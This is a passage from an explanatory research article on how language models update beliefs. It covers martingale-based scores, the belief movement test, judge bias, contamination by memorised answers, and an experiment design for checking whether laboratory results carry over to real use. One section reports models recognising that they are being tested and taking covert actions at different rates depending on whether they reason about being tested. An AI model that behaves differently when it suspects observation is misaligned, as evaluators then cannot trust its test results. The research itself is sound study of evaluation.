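These scores describe a single step of reasoning, so the effect of a small score can accumulate over several steps. If a model starts at 60%, does not tend to drift at 50%, and keeps the same score at every step, its belief after ten steps is 64% with a score of 0.037 and 77% with a score of 0.103.

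In forecasting, combinations with scores further from 0 were also less accurate. Those with scores near 0 did slightly better than always answering 50%, and those with scores around 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues describe entrenchment as a cause of the lost accuracy, but part of the variation came from a prompt that told models to argue only for what they already believed, which could harm accuracy in other ways. They did not establish the link for paper review, and they suspect that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard there.

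The study also provides little evidence about how models respond to news. The models did not search for anything between steps, so a positive score shows that they became more convinced of a view through their own reasoning, not that they would give an article too little weight. DeepSeek R1, the only model with extensive training in reasoning, became significantly less entrenched than the others.

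### Who reads the beliefs

GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and assigned a probability at each step, because the models did not state one themselves. It was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score may partly measure how persuasive the reasoning was to GPT-4o. Its probabilities correlated well with those of two people (0.88 and 0.72), but each person rated only about 20 problems.

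Random errors in these readings push the score down, so they would not explain the positive scores. Suppose a model's belief stays at 60%, but the judge reads it first as 65% and then correctly as 60%. The belief appears to fall by five points. Similarly, a reading that is too low tends to be followed by an apparent rise. If the standard deviation is 20 points for true beliefs and 8 points for the errors, a perfect Bayesian will score about −0.14.

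A positive score is therefore harder to dismiss than a negative one, but it could still come from a consistent bias in the judge. If GPT-4o gives less extreme numbers after reading one step than after reading ten, a model would look entrenched even if its belief never changed.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* offers a correction for random error, which uses the reading before the current one as the predictor. That reading has its own error, unrelated to the errors in the change. In a simulation of a perfect Bayesian with noisy readings, the ordinary score was −0.035 and the corrected one 0.002. (Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the problem during a search for bugs, although its proposed fix was incomplete.)

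After the correction, all five models in that study still overreacted to experimental results, with beliefs moving about three times as far after the first batch as in later rounds. He and colleagues found the opposite, but the two studies are compatible because theirs measured what happens when a model keeps thinking, rather than when new data arrive. A single score for how a model updates would hide this difference.

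### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) derives another test from the martingale property. For a Bayesian, movement (the sum of the squared changes in a probability p) equals, on average, the fall in uncertainty, measured as p × (1 − p). The earlier results on betting and option prices used this test.

Suppose a forecaster's probability goes from 50% to 70%, 40%, 60% and finally 90%.

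| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 70% to 40% | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 60% to 90% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The forecaster moved more than the gain in certainty seems to justify, but this isn't evidence of an error. A Bayesian who receives conflicting news will also go back and forth. Suppose one starts at 50% and sees two signals, each of which is right 75% of the time. If the signals agree, which happens in five cases out of eight, movement is 0.075 less than the fall in uncertainty. If they disagree, it is 0.125 more. Over all eight cases, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

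Usually, only an average over many paths can show that a reasoner updates badly, though a single path can show it if the movement is extreme. If a belief starts at 50% and ends in certainty, its expected movement is 0.25, so a Bayesian will produce a total above 5 at most 5% of the time. Reaching 5 would take twenty swings of 50 percentage points each. No single path can show too little movement, because a smooth climb in tiny steps may be correct, as when a politician only has to avoid a gaffe until election day to win. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the averaged test only when total movement across all paths is at least 3, which would take about a dozen paths like the one in the table.

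In a simulation, reasoners see 20 signals, each right 75% of the time, and then learn the answer. The ratio of belief movement to the fall in uncertainty is 1 for a Bayesian.

| Reasoner | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Prior weight of 0.75 | 2.44 |
| Evidence weight of 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Prior weight of 1.25 | 0.90 |
| Evidence weight of 0.75 | 0.73 |

Neglecting the prior has by far the largest effect, because the discounts accumulate.

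In a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others. Excess movement therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait of human forecasters, but nobody has shown the same for language models.

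### What these tests miss

A model that ignores all evidence can pass both tests. If it outputs 10% for every part in the factory and never revises that estimate, there are no revisions to predict. The agents that never mentioned decisive evidence in their own records could pass for the same reason. Adding the final outcome to each path detects a model whose fixed estimate was wrong on average, but a model that always outputs the correct base rate will still pass.

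The Martingale Score is also much less sensitive to some errors than to others. If the reasoner with the factory scanner gives the prior full weight but the evidence a weight of 0.5, its score at the same three priors is just 0.03. A reasoner could therefore score near 0 and still be severely conservative. Belief movement has a related weakness, since it cannot detect any error in an update that starts from exactly 50%.

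Scoring forecasts against outcomes covers some of these gaps, and the movement test covers a gap in scoring. A forecaster who uses only the latest signal can be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 75% chance happen 75% of the time. But the forecaster's probability will keep jumping without settling, which the movement test detects.

### An experiment that would measure transfer

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from comparing different models on different tasks, with beliefs measured in different ways. Augenblick and colleagues came closer to a direct test by checking one prediction about signal strength in both a card game and markets. But the card players and the traders were different people, and the study measured beliefs by stated probabilities in the game and by prices in the markets.

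A direct test would use the same wording to ask the same models for probabilities in a laboratory task and a real one. In the real task, the models could forecast open questions from recorded search results, giving a new probability every few days. The laboratory task would follow the same schedule, but the researcher would invent the question and generate the reports. The researcher would then change one feature of the laboratory task at a time.

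| Feature | Simple version | Version closer to real use |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods | The prompt states how often reports are right | The model estimates this from past reports |
| Source | A measuring instrument | A newspaper or a user |
| Signal strength | Likelihood ratios of about 4 | Mostly ratios close to 1 |
| Length of record | One report per date | Thirty reports per date, some of them copies |
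| Prior knowledge | Invented names | Real names |

The researcher can still estimate both weights in the laboratory versions, because the researcher generates the reports, but not in the real task. The comparison between the two would therefore use the Martingale Score, the movement ratio and accuracy, which work in both. The researcher should also make the real task more like the laboratory one, for example by giving the forecaster one article instead of thirty. If a feature matters in the laboratory but not in the real task, its effect probably depends on some other feature.

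The biochemistry study has already tested one row of this table. It gave models the real names of chemicals, then generic labels with the chemical properties, and finally a disguised problem about cars and animals. The experimental results were the same in all three versions, and the models overreacted in each. At least in that setting, prior knowledge did not change the direction of the error.

Suppose model A moves too much in the laboratory task, with a movement ratio of 1.3, and model B moves too little, with a ratio of 0.8. If both models make the same errors when they forecast real events, the laboratory finding transfers. If both move too much on real events, the direction of the error depends on the task, and a developer who had tested only B in the laboratory would have wrongly expected it to move too little. The finding might also transfer in part, if the models' ratios all rise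 but keep their order. A developer could then use the laboratory results to predict which model moves most, but not whether that model moves too much.

If one feature reverses the error, laboratory results may still predict behaviour in real tasks that share the laboratory's version of that feature. Making the same change in both settings would give better evidence. For example, showing a model its earlier answer makes it revise less in the laboratory and appears to do so in forecasting, so an experiment could test whether the effect is similar in size in both.

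A lack of correlation between the two tasks would not rule out transfer, because the real-task scores might be too noisy. The researcher can check this by splitting the real questions in half and testing whether each model's score on one half predicts its score on the other. If it doesn't, no laboratory task could be expected to predict the real-task scores either. Asking each question twice in separate conversations would also help, because the researcher can use one answer as the earlier belief in the regression and the other to calculate the change.

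If a model's error differs between the tasks, other methods can help find the cause. Graded questions about a replayed record can distinguish a failure to derive predictions from a failure to weigh them. Editing the data can show whether the model used the evidence at all. For forecasts, market prices and the error-revision regression provide further checks.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-matched experiment could fail if the model can tell which task is the test. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. In one, the model guessed that the user was "seeing if I'll just validate whatever you say". Many of the pushback experiments test for that, and a model that suspects this has a reason to hold firm that it would not have with an ordinary user.

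Such suspicions may be growing more common. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra voiced them much more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about its alignment.

It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results. In one experiment, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. These studies mostly concern safety-related behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about belief updating.

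Recognising a test could affect how a model updates even if the model isn't trying to look good. A model may write out Bayes' rule when it recognises a textbook probability problem, but not use the rule when it reads three news stories. Laboratory tests would then underestimate the error in real use.

Discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test only partly solves the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found few such mentions in its own tasks, with rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed between test and deployment prompts, but this finding does not show that the difference affected their answers.

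The matched experiment could also vary whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. The researcher could tell the model in some runs that the task is a test and present the same evidence as ordinary work in others. If the updates are the same size, recognition probably doesn't explain differences between the laboratory and real use. The ordinary work would have to be convincing, and prompts taken from real use would help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation of this kind, based on the company's internal use of its coding agent Codex.

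### Problems with remembered answers

A model's training data may also contain the answer to a test. The cab problem has been in print for decades, and its answer of 41% appears in many explanations of base-rate neglect, so a model trained on them can give the right answer without using the base rate. Changing the numbers is an easy check. If 5% of cabs are Green and a witness who is right 90% of the time says the cab was Green, the probability that it was Green is 32%. A model that answers 41% is probably repeating the published answer, and one that answers 90% is ignoring the base rate, which it seemed to use in the original version.

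The biochemistry study includes a clear case of models relying on memory in real data. One of its datasets covered 192 possible perovskites, a class of crystalline materials, and the models chose three at a time. All the models consistently included one of the best three candidates in their first batch, before seeing any results. A random batch would do so about 5% of the time. When the researchers replaced the names with labels but kept the chemical properties, the pattern disappeared, and they dropped the dataset from their main results.

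Memory can also mislead a model. In another dataset, the best choice of one ingredient was an obscure compound, CgMe-PPh. With real names shown, GPT-5.4 chose it only 5.6% of the time and the much more widely cited XPhos 63% of the time. In the fully disguised version, it chose CgMe-PPh 48.5% of the time. An observer who saw only the real-name version might conclude that GPT-5.4 was ignoring its results, when it had rarely tried the compound that would have produced the best ones.

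Hiding names removes useful knowledge along with memorised answers, so a worse result afterwards does not prove that a model had memorised the data. A correct and confident answer before any evidence is a better sign of memorisation. In forecasting, researchers can avoid memorised outcomes by using questions whose outcomes became known only after the model's training ended. Otherwise, a model that has memorised the outcome may start at 99% and stay there, which both the Martingale Score and the movement test would rate as perfectly rational.
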